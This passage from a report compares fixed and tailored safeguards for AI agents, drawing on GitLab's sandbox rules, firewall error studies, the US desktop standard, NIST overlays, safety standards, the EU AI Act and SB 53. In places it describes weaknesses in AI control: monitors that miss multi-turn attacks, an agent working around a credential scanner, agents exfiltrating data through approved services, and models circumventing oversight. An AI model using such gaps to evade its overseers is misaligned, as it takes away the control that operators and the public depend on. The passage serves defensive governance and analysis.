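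If Cloudflare's systems can't read a new configuration, they now also keep using the last working one where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". An AI monitor could do the same after a bad update. The previous version is probably better than no monitor, and using it is less disruptive than failing closed by blocking the agent. But the old version would be a poor choice if the update was meant to stop an attack already under way.

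Cloudflare is also dividing some services into independent copies for different groups of customers. This can give a company some of the protection of separate safeguards without designing each one from scratch. If one copy receives a bad update, the others keep working, but any design flaw is present in all of them.

Cloudflare updates the least critical copies first and the most critical ones more slowly, which is sensible for routine improvements. But when an AI safeguard needs an urgent repair, the agent with production credentials could wait the longest for it, even though that agent could do the most damage. The company could let urgent repairs skip this sequence, but Cloudflare's December outage began with a rushed change meant to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw. That change and the November file both caused failures within seconds of reaching the network. Even a trial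 of a few minutes would probably have caught them, and few repairs are too urgent to wait that long.

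## What does it take to manage many configurations?

A company can send an urgent repair to all its deployments only if it knows which deployments it has. Keeping track of them is hard because teams start trials and connect new tools without telling anybody, and forget about old agents. Tailoring safeguards to each deployment adds to what the company has to track.

### What a company has to record

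The basic tool is an inventory with one entry per deployment. Each entry needs an owner, a named person who answers for the deployment and has the authority to change or stop it. It should also list every departure from the baseline, with the reason, the person who approved it and the date it ends. An entry for the invoice agent described earlier might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The manager of the accounts software |
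| Users | 40 accounts staff |
| Access | Reads the invoice folders and sends email inside the company |
| Departure from the baseline | May contact a website that checks tax numbers; the security team approved this until 30 June |
| Last tests | Sandbox, monitor and stop procedure, all on the current model |
| Review again if | The model changes, the agent gains a tool, a new group starts using it, or an exception runs out |

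The end date matters because people ask for exceptions when they need them but have little reason to give them up afterwards. If this exception expires automatically, somebody has to decide that the agent still needs the website before renewing it.

Tests after each model update catch changes in the model, but a deployment can also change while the model stays the same. If the invoice agent gains a payment tool, its worst mistake becomes a lost payment rather than a bad summary. If sales staff start using it, they may not know the suppliers well enough to spot errors in its summaries. Either change should trigger a review. Having software enforce this is safer than relying on memory. For example, the access system could block a new tool until the owner has updated the entry.

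A company that generates rules for each task can't list them all in an inventory. It could record the templates and the fixed outer limit instead.

### Counting the reviews

Suppose a company has six deployments and three layers of safeguards (containment, monitoring and intervention), and reviews each layer whenever it adopts a new model release, which happens five times a year. It does 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 reviews a year if every deployment has its own safeguards, and 5 × 3 = 15 if all six share the same ones.

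The second figure is too low because a shared safeguard can still fail in one setting, as Google's probes did on long prompts. The company therefore has to examine the safeguard once per release and also try it in each deployment. Say an examination takes eight hours and a trial takes two:

| | All separate | All shared |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations a year | 90 | 15 |
| Trials a year | 90 | 90 |
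| Hours a year | 900 | 300 |

The shared design saves two-thirds of the work, less than the five-sixths estimated from the simple count. If the examination and the trial took five hours each, the shared design would need 525 hours and the saving would fall to 42%.

Changes to the deployments further reduce the percentage saved. If each deployment gains a tool or a group of users four times a year, the company must do 24 more reviews and test three safeguards in each. That adds 144 hours under either design, since the safeguards haven't changed. The totals become 1,044 and 444 hours, a saving of 57%.

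By the same arithmetic, a single exception adds 15 examinations a year, or 120 hours, if five deployments share their safeguards and the agent with production credentials has its own three. Three weeks of one person's time seems worth spending on an agent that could delete a customer database, but not on an internal chat service. Setting a different alarm threshold on a shared monitor would take much less time.

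These hours are invented, and the real ones could differ a lot between safeguards. Testing a sandbox may take minutes, while testing a monitor requires many simulated attacks in each context.

### GitLab's sandbox rules

Software teams use GitLab's platform to store and test code, and they can also run AI agents there. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the rules for agents on a runner, a machine that carries out a project's automated jobs. These rules combine a fixed baseline with tailoring.

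As of December 2026, an agent in the sandbox can write only to its working folder and a temporary folder. It can't read the SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines. By default it can contact only four destinations: two local addresses, the customer's GitLab site, and the GitLab service that coordinates agents. Projects can't remove any of these, but they can request more in a settings file.

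An administrator decides how much the settings file can change. In flexible mode, a project can loosen the administrator's rules. In strict mode, it can only tighten them:

| What a project may want to change | Flexible mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| Allow more websites | GitLab adds them to the administrator's list | GitLab ignores them |
| Block more websites | GitLab adds them to the administrator's list | The same |
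| Use GitLab's list of recommended websites | The project can turn it on or off | The project can only turn it off |
| Reach every local socket, a channel between programs on the same machine | The project can turn it on or off | The project can only turn it off |

The third row is a single switch, but it turns on a recommended list of well over 100 entries, including code-sharing sites and cloud storage. GitLab warns that an agent could send data out through them. In a guide to testing these rules, GitLab also notes that an agent that takes over an approved service gains that service's connections too. OpenAI found the same weakness in its training environment. The list is off by default, but people running a project that needs one site for downloading software may turn on the whole list because that is easier.

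These rules apply only if the sandbox starts. The job's software package has to include the sandbox program, and the runner has to give it enough privileges. If either condition isn't met, GitLab by default runs the agent without the sandbox and puts a warning in the job's log. The agent can then contact anything the runner can, even though the administrator's settings page still shows strict mode.

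GitLab chose this default so that jobs keep working. It is reasonable where the customer has already put a firewall around the runner. Elsewhere it is risky, because people usually read a job's log only if the job failed. If a company ran 1,000 jobs a day on 20 runners, spread evenly across them, and one runner lacked the privileges, about 50 jobs a day would run unprotected with nothing visibly wrong.

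Administrators can now require the sandbox, so that a job that can't start it fails, and projects can't override the requirement. GitLab added this option in version 19.6, although the sandbox had been generally available since version 18.8. GitLab documents that it still can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software package or setup commands, because the project then controls the program that GitLab checks for.

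The setup commands also run before the sandbox starts. According to the Japanese version of GitLab's guide, they have access to the credentials of whoever launched the job, so anyone who can edit the settings file can affect what runs with other people's credentials. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change to the file. This is practical because GitLab reads the file only from the project's main branch, so changes take effect only after they are merged there.

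The same platform, by contrast, fails closed when it decides which tools an agent may use. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the agent gets no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing. A project's tool rules can also only match or tighten its group's. But if nobody has written a rule for a tool, the agent may always use it, so the protection still depends on an administrator having thought of that tool.

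An inventory that recorded only settings would miss the unprotected jobs. GitLab suggests running a test job that prints evidence of what the sandbox allows. A company could run such a job on every runner, have it try to access a forbidden website and a forbidden folder, and record the result in the inventory. It could repeat the test whenever the runner or software package changes. For the same reason, recording when the monitor last caught a planted attack is more useful than recording that monitoring is on.

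### How often people get configurations wrong

Some of the best figures on configuration errors come from firewalls, which control what traffic may enter or leave a network. Avishai Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) examined the rules of 37 company firewalls, all of one brand, for 12 kinds of error. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had at least one rule that let in any type of service from outside, which Wool calls a gross mistake.

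*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise with 84 firewalls from two manufacturers and 36 kinds of error. More than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing services that several internet worms had used to spread.

These firewalls may be worse than average. They belonged to organisations that wanted an audit, and Wool co-founded the company that sells the auditing software. The firewalls in the second study also date from 2003 to 2005. But Wool counted only breaches of general security guidelines, so he would have missed a rule that was sensible in general but wrong for the organisation using it.

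Both studies found more errors in more complicated firewalls. In the first, Wool measured complexity by adding up the rules, the network objects they refer to and the number of pairs of network connections. The number of kinds of error was then roughly:

errors = ln(complexity) + 1.5

A firewall with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 8.4 kinds of error, and one with a complexity of 100 would have about 6.1. Wool therefore advises companies to give a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

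The formula gives some support to tailoring, since simpler firewalls have fewer errors, but it also suggests that splitting one firewall into many increases the total. If a company replaced one firewall of complexity 1,000 with ten of complexity 100, it would have about 61 errors to find and repair instead of 8.4. The formula compares different companies' firewalls, so it can't predict exactly what would happen if one company split its own, and the ten might contain copies of the same mistake. Still, small separate configurations seem to make sense mainly when each one limits the damage a failure can do and has an owner who will maintain it.

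Better defaults helped less than one might expect. In the first study, firewalls with newer software averaged 7.2 kinds of error, compared with 9.6 for older software. The manufacturer had changed several defaults, which should have removed up to five kinds of error. But customers who upgraded kept their old rules, so Wool thinks the safer defaults reached only those who started from scratch. In the second study, newer software made no significant difference. A company that improves its AI baseline could have the same problem if its existing agents keep their original settings.

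Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), studied how many settings people use. Their main source was a commercial storage system with 412 settings and many thousands of installations. Fewer than 1% of users had changed 54% of the settings, while most users had changed only 6% of them. Xu and colleagues estimate that the manufacturer could hide or remove about half of the settings and affect fewer than 1% of users. But manufacturers seldom do this. Each release of the storage system added about 14 settings and removed about two.

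They also studied 620 configuration problems that users of this system and three open-source systems had reported. Depending on the system, 17–49% came from people who couldn't find the right setting or work out what value to give it. Of the actual errors described in enough detail to judge, 18–53% came from keeping a default setting that should have been changed. In one case, about a dozen machines lost data because their owner had kept the default storage location, a temporary folder that was cleared on restart.

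A baseline can fail because people change too much or too little of it. Xu and colleagues believe that fewer settings would reduce errors but say their data can't prove it. Their findings do suggest that an AI safeguard should have no default for the few settings that depend on the deployment, such as which folders hold sensitive files, so that nobody can start the agent without choosing them. Most of the other settings could be fixed or hidden.

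Agents are gaining settings quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that rules for the agents' behaviour were moving from written prompts into configuration files. The changes in that one quarter forced them to revise three of their earlier conclusions substantially. Moving rules into configuration files should make them easier to check and enforce, but it also gives users more to get wrong. Codex can now import a user's settings from Claude Code, and like the firewall upgrades, this could carry loose permissions into a product with a different sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues didn't count users' mistakes, so the firewall studies are still the better guide to error rates.

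### The US government's standard desktop

The US government tried the opposite approach in 2007, when it ordered its agencies to use one standard configuration on their Windows desktops and laptops. The idea came from the Air Force. According to iTnews' *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security*, the Air Force had thousands of software configurations, and patching them was slow and took a lot of manual work. It planned to replace them with three and expected to save more than $100 million over six years, although some of that would presumably come from merging 47 contracts into two. Route Fifty's *DOD's standards bearer* (2008) reports that the resulting standard reached more than 500,000 Air Force computers.

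The government's version, the Federal Desktop Core Configuration, had 674 settings, covering matters such as password length, encryption and who could install software. Agencies had until February 2008 to apply them. The US Government Accountability Office's audit *Information Security* (2010) examined 24 major agencies and found that, by September 2009, none had applied every setting to every computer the order covered.

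All of them had instead chosen their own baseline, with exceptions. Of the 23 agencies that gave GAO a list, all had weakened at least one setting, 15 had weakened ten or more, and six had weakened at least 40. The most any agency had weakened was between 76 and 130, or up to 19% of the total. Agencies made exceptions because some settings broke older software, conflicted with their own policies, or stopped administrators from doing their jobs or helping users remotely. Seven agencies also made some settings stricter.

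Many agencies made the same exceptions. For example, 21 of the 23 agencies had relaxed the rule on which encryption methods a computer must use. When nearly every agency needs an exception, it makes more sense to change the baseline or fix the shared problem than to approve the same exception 21 times. The government did drop 40 settings from its first draft after agencies reported problems.

The claimed benefits match the argument for shared safeguards. An agency with fewer configurations has fewer combinations to test a patch on, so it can install the patch sooner. Support staff can solve a problem once and reuse the solution elsewhere. Officials at two agencies credited the standard with protecting their computers from recent infections, and ten agencies reported better security or more awareness of security. However, most of this evidence is officials' opinion, and GAO reports that agencies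 still had difficulty measuring the benefits.

Agencies had difficulty keeping track of their exceptions. Four of the 23 agencies with exceptions hadn't fully documented them, and eight of the 24 agencies overall had no policy for having a designated official approve them. The Treasury counted its exceptions every month, but Treasury OIG's *Treasury's Federal Desktop Core Configuration Deviation Tracking Process Is Inadequate* concluded that the department's policies and procedures still needed improvement. A count alone is a poor measure of risk, because one weakened encryption rule may matter more than 20 changes to screen savers.

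The government had also left the rules for exceptions unclear. Its budget office, which ran the programme, said full compliance meant no exceptions, yet it let agencies document exceptions and later required approval for them. Only one agency understood the order to forbid exceptions. Others thought applying 85–95% of the settings was enough, and most treated at least some of their exceptions as permanent. Agencies also had to submit plans about three months before they saw the settings.

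Agencies' reports also differed from the actual settings on their computers. The Interior Department's inspector general tested the department's computers in summer 2009 and found that they complied with 68% of the settings on average, which fell short of what the department had reported to GAO. But when another agency ran tests at three agencies, it found that all three had applied the standard more fully than they had reported. Fifteen of the 24 agencies had deployed an approved tool for checking the settings automatically, and the rest had at best a partial view of their computers' settings.

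The programme failed to achieve complete uniformity, but it worked better as a baseline with exceptions, because even the agency with the most exceptions had weakened no more than a fifth of the settings. The government had also limited the standard to fairly similar machines. It left out servers, industrial control systems and specialised scientific equipment, which suggests that it never expected one configuration to suit every deployment.

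The standard covered only Windows XP and Vista, so it could not last long. Tripwire, a security software vendor, says it evolved into the United States Government Configuration Baseline starting in 2010, about three years after the original order. A company that adopts five AI models a year would adopt 15 in that time and would need to review its baseline for each.

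## How do standards and laws divide what is fixed from what is adjusted?

The US government's desktop standard was a single list of settings, and agencies had to improvise their own rules for departing from it. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a more general method designed to allow departures. Federal agencies must apply a minimum set of NIST's controls, which include staff training and access limits. Other organisations can use the method voluntarily.

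### Choosing a baseline and tailoring it

An agency first rates the harm that would result if a system's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. Each of the three ratings is low, moderate or high, and the highest determines which of NIST's three baselines the system gets. For the invoice agent described earlier, a leak or a corrupted record might do moderate harm. An outage would do little harm, because staff could read the invoices themselves. The agent would therefore get the moderate baseline.

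The agency then tailors that baseline. These are the main steps, with invented examples for the invoice agent:

| Step | What the agency does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Removes controls that don't apply to the system | The agent runs on a server without a wireless connection, so the agency drops the rules for wireless access |
| Compensating controls | Replaces a control it can't use with comparable protection | The accounts team is too small for one person to set up the agent and another to check it, so the agency audits the agent more often |
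| Parameter values | Fills in the blanks that NIST leaves in a control | The agency disables the agent's account after 30 days without use |
| Additions | Adds controls for threats that the baseline leaves out | The agency adds a control against sending data to outsiders |

NIST's method allows tailoring to lower protection as well as raise it, because scoping can remove a requirement altogether. Choosing a parameter value only changes a setting, and a compensating control meets the same requirement with a different mechanism.

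To limit abuse, NIST makes agencies account for every control in the baseline. An agency that removes one must record a reason based on risk, and the responsible officials must approve it. Agencies can consider cost, but they can't remove a control that a law requires. The government's budget office can also forbid them to tailor particular controls.

These rules work only if agencies follow them. *Step 2 Specify Controls*, a guide from the security certification company HITRUST, calls NIST's tailoring process "neither prescriptive nor managed" and says organisations skip it more often than not. HITRUST has a competing framework to promote and gives no figures for this claim, but the audit of the desktop standard did find agencies with undocumented exceptions.

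NIST also lists insider threats, meaning people who misuse access they legitimately have, among the conditions its baselines don't address. An AI agent that works around a credential scanner is a similar problem, because it already has an account and permissions. A company that runs capable agents should probably treat even the high baseline as incomplete.

NIST encourages agencies to share safeguards, which it calls common controls. For example, one team might run a login service that the agency's other systems inherit. NIST expects sharing to save money and make the protection more stable and secure. But the owner of each system still has to decide whether the shared control protects that system well enough.

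### Least privilege in an AI overlay

Organisations with similar systems often need similar changes to a baseline. An overlay makes those changes once for all of them. It is a set of controls tailored to a type of technology, industry or environment, and each organisation can tailor it further for its own system.

Least privilege, the principle behind the per-task access rules described earlier, is control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which reproduces the catalogue, it applies to processes acting for users as well as to users themselves. The low baseline omits this control. The moderate baseline includes it with six enhancements, such as logging the use of privileged functions, and the high baseline adds a seventh, which restricts privileged commands sent over a network.

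An agency that rates an internal chat tool as low-impact doesn't have to apply least privilege to it. That may be reasonable if the tool only answers questions. If the tool later gains access to staff email, the agency has to notice that the rating is out of date, because its checklist won't include the missing control.

Some enhancements leave a blank for the organisation to fill in. One prevents software from running with more privileges than the person who started it, and the organisation specifies which software this covers. FedRAMP is the US programme that approves cloud services for government use. Its *Access Control* fills in the blank centrally, covering any software except what the provider has explicitly documented. None of NIST's three baselines includes this enhancement, so FedRAMP has both added it and fixed its setting for a whole class of systems.

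In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of its first AI overlay. It covers predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data, with predictive maintenance of machines and the screening of job applicants as examples. For AC-6, the least-privilege control, the outline keeps the wording, sets no values and changes only the explanatory text. Under the new text, organisations should apply least privilege to services, models and AI agents as well as people. The text also suggests separate identities for the pipeline that trains the model, the service that runs it and the agents that monitor it, with each account restricted to particular data and computing resources.

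In the maintenance example, the training pipeline might have permission to read past repair records but not to order repairs. The running model could read sensor data and order repairs, but it couldn't change the records used to train its successor. An attacker who took over either one's account could do less damage than if the two shared an account.

The outline treats ten other controls the same way. It revises the explanatory text for all ten, changes no requirements, and sets only one parameter, which governs when to scan for vulnerabilities. Six of the 11 controls are not in the moderate baseline, including one against sending data out. So the overlay mostly adds existing controls and explains how they apply to AI. This is deliberate. NIST says in its slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for any other software.

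An organisation that already uses NIST's controls could easily adopt such an overlay. The overlay would help less with problems specific to AI monitors. For real-time monitoring, for instance, the outline leaves the organisation to set the alert thresholds and work out how much they should differ between deployments.

### No draft yet

NIST plans an introductory volume on its method, followed by four volumes of overlays covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, in that order. The volume on agents comes last, although agents can directly do damage that a predictive model could do only through other people or software. That volume will draw on more than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security.

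The project is behind schedule. NIST aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to between April and June 2026, and the target for finishing the series to 2027. In May, it was still drafting both volumes. At the start of December, the project's page had the January outline but no drafts.

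On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* attributes the change to an executive order of 29 September that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project still covers ordinary predictive models, and NIST has not altered documents it published under the old name.

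### Integrity levels

NIST's baselines list safeguards but mostly don't state how reliably each one must work. IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard mentioned earlier, sets reliability requirements at four safety integrity levels, and requires higher reliability when the equipment has to control more risk.

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the company will accept an explosion at most once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2% of the time, which puts it in level 2. If the same reactor, with the same fault, stood next to a town, the company might accept an explosion only once in 50,000 years. The limit on shutdown failures would then be ten times stricter, at 0.02%, which is level 3.

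These are the levels for equipment that has to act only occasionally. The last column uses the earlier rule of dividing three by the number of tests:

| Integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Tests without a failure to show this level with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | About 30,000 |

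By this measure, Google's selected probe would reach level 1 for short attacks but no level for multi-turn attacks, because it missed about a quarter of those. A company could have every control in a NIST baseline and still rely on a monitor like this.

The comparison overstates the monitor's reliability, because attackers search for requests that a monitor misses, whereas a valve's failure rate doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Software faults are also present from the start instead of developing through wear, so IEC 61508 calls for stricter development methods at higher integrity levels, in addition to considering failure rates. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the first. Integrity levels are still a useful idea for AI, because a company can use one type of monitor everywhere but demand much stronger evidence before relying on it in a dangerous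 setting.

### Parts that carry assumptions

A company that makes computer chips for cars often doesn't know which cars will use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, allows the company to develop a chip as a "safety element out of context". The company writes down what it assumes about the car and shows that the chip is safe if those assumptions hold. Each carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold for its car.

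For example, the chip maker might assume that the car will reach a safe state within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal. If a car takes 200 milliseconds, the carmaker can't rely on the chip maker's safety argument as it stands. The carmaker has to analyse the difference, and either the car or the chip may need to change.

An AI developer could supply a similar list with a model. For a model that helps hospital staff, it might begin like this:

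| What the developer assumes | What the hospital has to check |
|---|---|
| A person checks each answer before acting on it | Whether staff have the time and knowledge to do so, including at night |
| The model can't change medical records | What permissions the model's account has |
| The developer can monitor conversations | Whether the hospital's privacy agreement prevents this |
| Staff can stop using the model at any time | Whether treatment can continue without it |

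Such a list could never be complete, because hospital staff can ask a language model almost anything, whereas a chip has defined inputs and outputs. The hospital also can't verify most claims about how the model behaves internally, but it can check its own staffing, permissions and contracts, which the developer often can't.

In its AI overlay, NIST also assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, so the overlay may include an enhancement without the control it builds on. A small company that copied the overlay without checking that it had applied the baseline could lack the controls that the enhancements depend on.

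OpenAI does part of this for its own decisions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. Those conditions could also be useful to customers, who would be the first to know if one occurred.

### Why a safety case depends on the environment

A safety case makes this kind of reasoning explicit. It starts with a claim, such as "this system is safe for this use in this environment", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Some of these are about the environment, and if one of those becomes false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the system hasn't changed.

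The classic example of reliable software failing in a new setting is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but that record was evidence only about Ariane 4's flight path. The engineers had left one calculation unprotected because a value related to horizontal speed could not grow too large for it on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so the value grew too large and the software failed. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

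The safety cases that OpenAI requires for agents' research jobs depend on the environment too. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will quickly detect an attempt, and that staff can stop the run. The configuration mistake in September made the first claim false. OpenAI's new automatic stop tests that claim during the run.

The same case can't cover internal deployment, where employees may deliberately give the model internet access. That is a good reason for OpenAI's reviews between stages, and also a reason to write each assumption so that software or a named person can check it. For example, "the model's account can't contact outside addresses" is much easier to test than "the environment is secure".

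### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bases some rules on how AI is used and others on the model itself. Its strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, controlling critical infrastructure and deciding who gets certain public benefits.

Article 14 requires effective human oversight of these systems, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out. Separately, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

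The Act sets firmer requirements for what oversight must achieve. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. A recruiter might do this by closing the program, while a power company would need a planned handover to other controls.

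In a few cases, the Act fixes the mechanism as well. If a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators presumably left less room for tailoring here because a mistaken match can lead to an arrest.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, do not depend on whether customers use a model to write advertisements or to run a power station. Developers must document each model and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

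The measures can still vary. OpenAI tailors its safeguards to a model's capability, deployment and method of release. In this report's terms, the Act fixes the requirement for general-purpose models and leaves most mechanisms and settings to the developer.

The duties attached to a model and the oversight rules that depend on its use also have different timetables. Duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The oversight rules in Article 14 were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August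 2028, more than two years after the duties on new models began.

### Internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. It applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

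The framework must cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months. These rules can therefore apply to a model before any customer has used it.

The EU rules are less clear on this point. The AI Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It is hard to tell how this exemption would apply to a powerful research model that a company never releases.

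OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", with the internal coverage limited to the risk that models circumvent oversight. This seems narrower than SB 53, which gives circumvention as only one example of a risk from internal use. In practice, OpenAI does more than this wording requires, since it reviews models before deploying them internally. It also says its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond legal requirements.

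SB 53 also leaves a gap for serious incidents that fall short of catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, was serious, but the known damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. A company could manage its catastrophic risks as the law requires and still have weak safeguards against an incident of that size.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes ten practices that the three US agencies issued in October 2026 for training and evaluating highly capable agents, particularly those with reduced safeguards. Under these voluntary practices, developers should give agents only the access a task needs, send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails. Before restarting agents after an incident, they should check that the monitors, network limits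 and stop mechanisms work.

These practices would have ruled out much of the July arrangement. They are a baseline for settings that lack other safeguards, but they are voluntary, so a developer in a hurry can ignore them.

### Who can go below the baseline?

These standards and laws all combine something fixed with something adjustable, but they give different people the power to reduce protection:

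| Scheme | Who sets the baseline | What varies with the setting | How protection can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's baselines | NIST | Controls and their values | An official approves a recorded reason |
| IEC 61508 | The standards body | The integrity level for each safety function | An analyst rates the risk lower |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | EU legislators | The form of human oversight | A provider argues that the use isn't high-risk |
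| SB 53 | The developer, within limits set by the state | Whatever the developer's framework allows | The developer changes its framework and publishes the reason |

SB 53 sets the weakest baseline of these because the developer writes most of it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Publishing the framework counters that incentive, since customers and rivals can see when a company weakens it.

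How a system is classified may matter more than formal exceptions. Under NIST's method, rating a system low instead of moderate removes the least-privilege requirement without anyone requesting an exception. The EU AI Act lets a provider treat some systems on the high-risk list as lower-risk if, for example, they only do a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this judgment and can't use the exemption for systems that profile people. Classification can also go wrong where no law is involved, as when OpenAI mistakenly judged its hacking tests less risky than other work and left them without monitors. An organisation should therefore have somebody outside the team check the classification, as well as any exceptions that follow.

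It should also be clear who can tighten the safeguards later. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses developers' published frameworks, other public documents and current laws to reconstruct how a typical AI company governs its internal agents. It found a named person or body with the power to widen a deployment temporarily before an audit, but none with the power to narrow one. The documents also described access rules, lists of permitted commands and sandboxes without identifying who writes the policies behind them. Many small changes could then weaken the protection, even if a reviewer had approved each one.

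Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have assigned these responsibilities privately. OpenAI's Control Room, for instance, lets a researcher stop a job. But this stops only that job, and somebody still needs the authority to reduce what the next one may access.

### When a model has no settled use

NIST's method rates a system by the harm its failure could cause, and IEC 61508 starts with a hazard in a particular plant. Neither can classify a general-purpose model apart from its deployment, because the harm depends on what people connect it to. Carlucci and colleagues note that there is no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI yet.

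One response is to assume that a model will be put to its most dangerous use. This makes sense for protecting the model from theft, since a thief could use it for anything. It makes less sense for human oversight, because a person would have to supervise a model that drafts advertisements as closely as one that controls a power station.

The EU instead applies some duties to the model and adds others when someone puts it to a high-risk use. Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant, and an employer turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants. The employer takes on the provider's duties, including designing human oversight, because it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. The employer may not realise this, especially if it only wrote a new prompt and gave the assistant access to a folder of applications.

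The employer may also lack the information it needs. The Act normally requires the original provider to cooperate and supply technical documentation, but a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its assistant doesn't have to supply that documentation. This exception protects a provider from responsibility for uses it never intended. But the employer would have to do what ISO 26262 would describe as verifying a part without a full list of its assumptions.

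A provider that prohibits a use could reduce this problem by enforcing the ban where it can, for example by refusing to connect the assistant to recruitment software. The employer could use the reviews described earlier to check whether a new tool or type of data changes an agent's purpose. An agent that both summarises invoices and ranks job applicants has two uses, and the employer should classify it for the riskier one or give each task to a separate agent with its own permissions.
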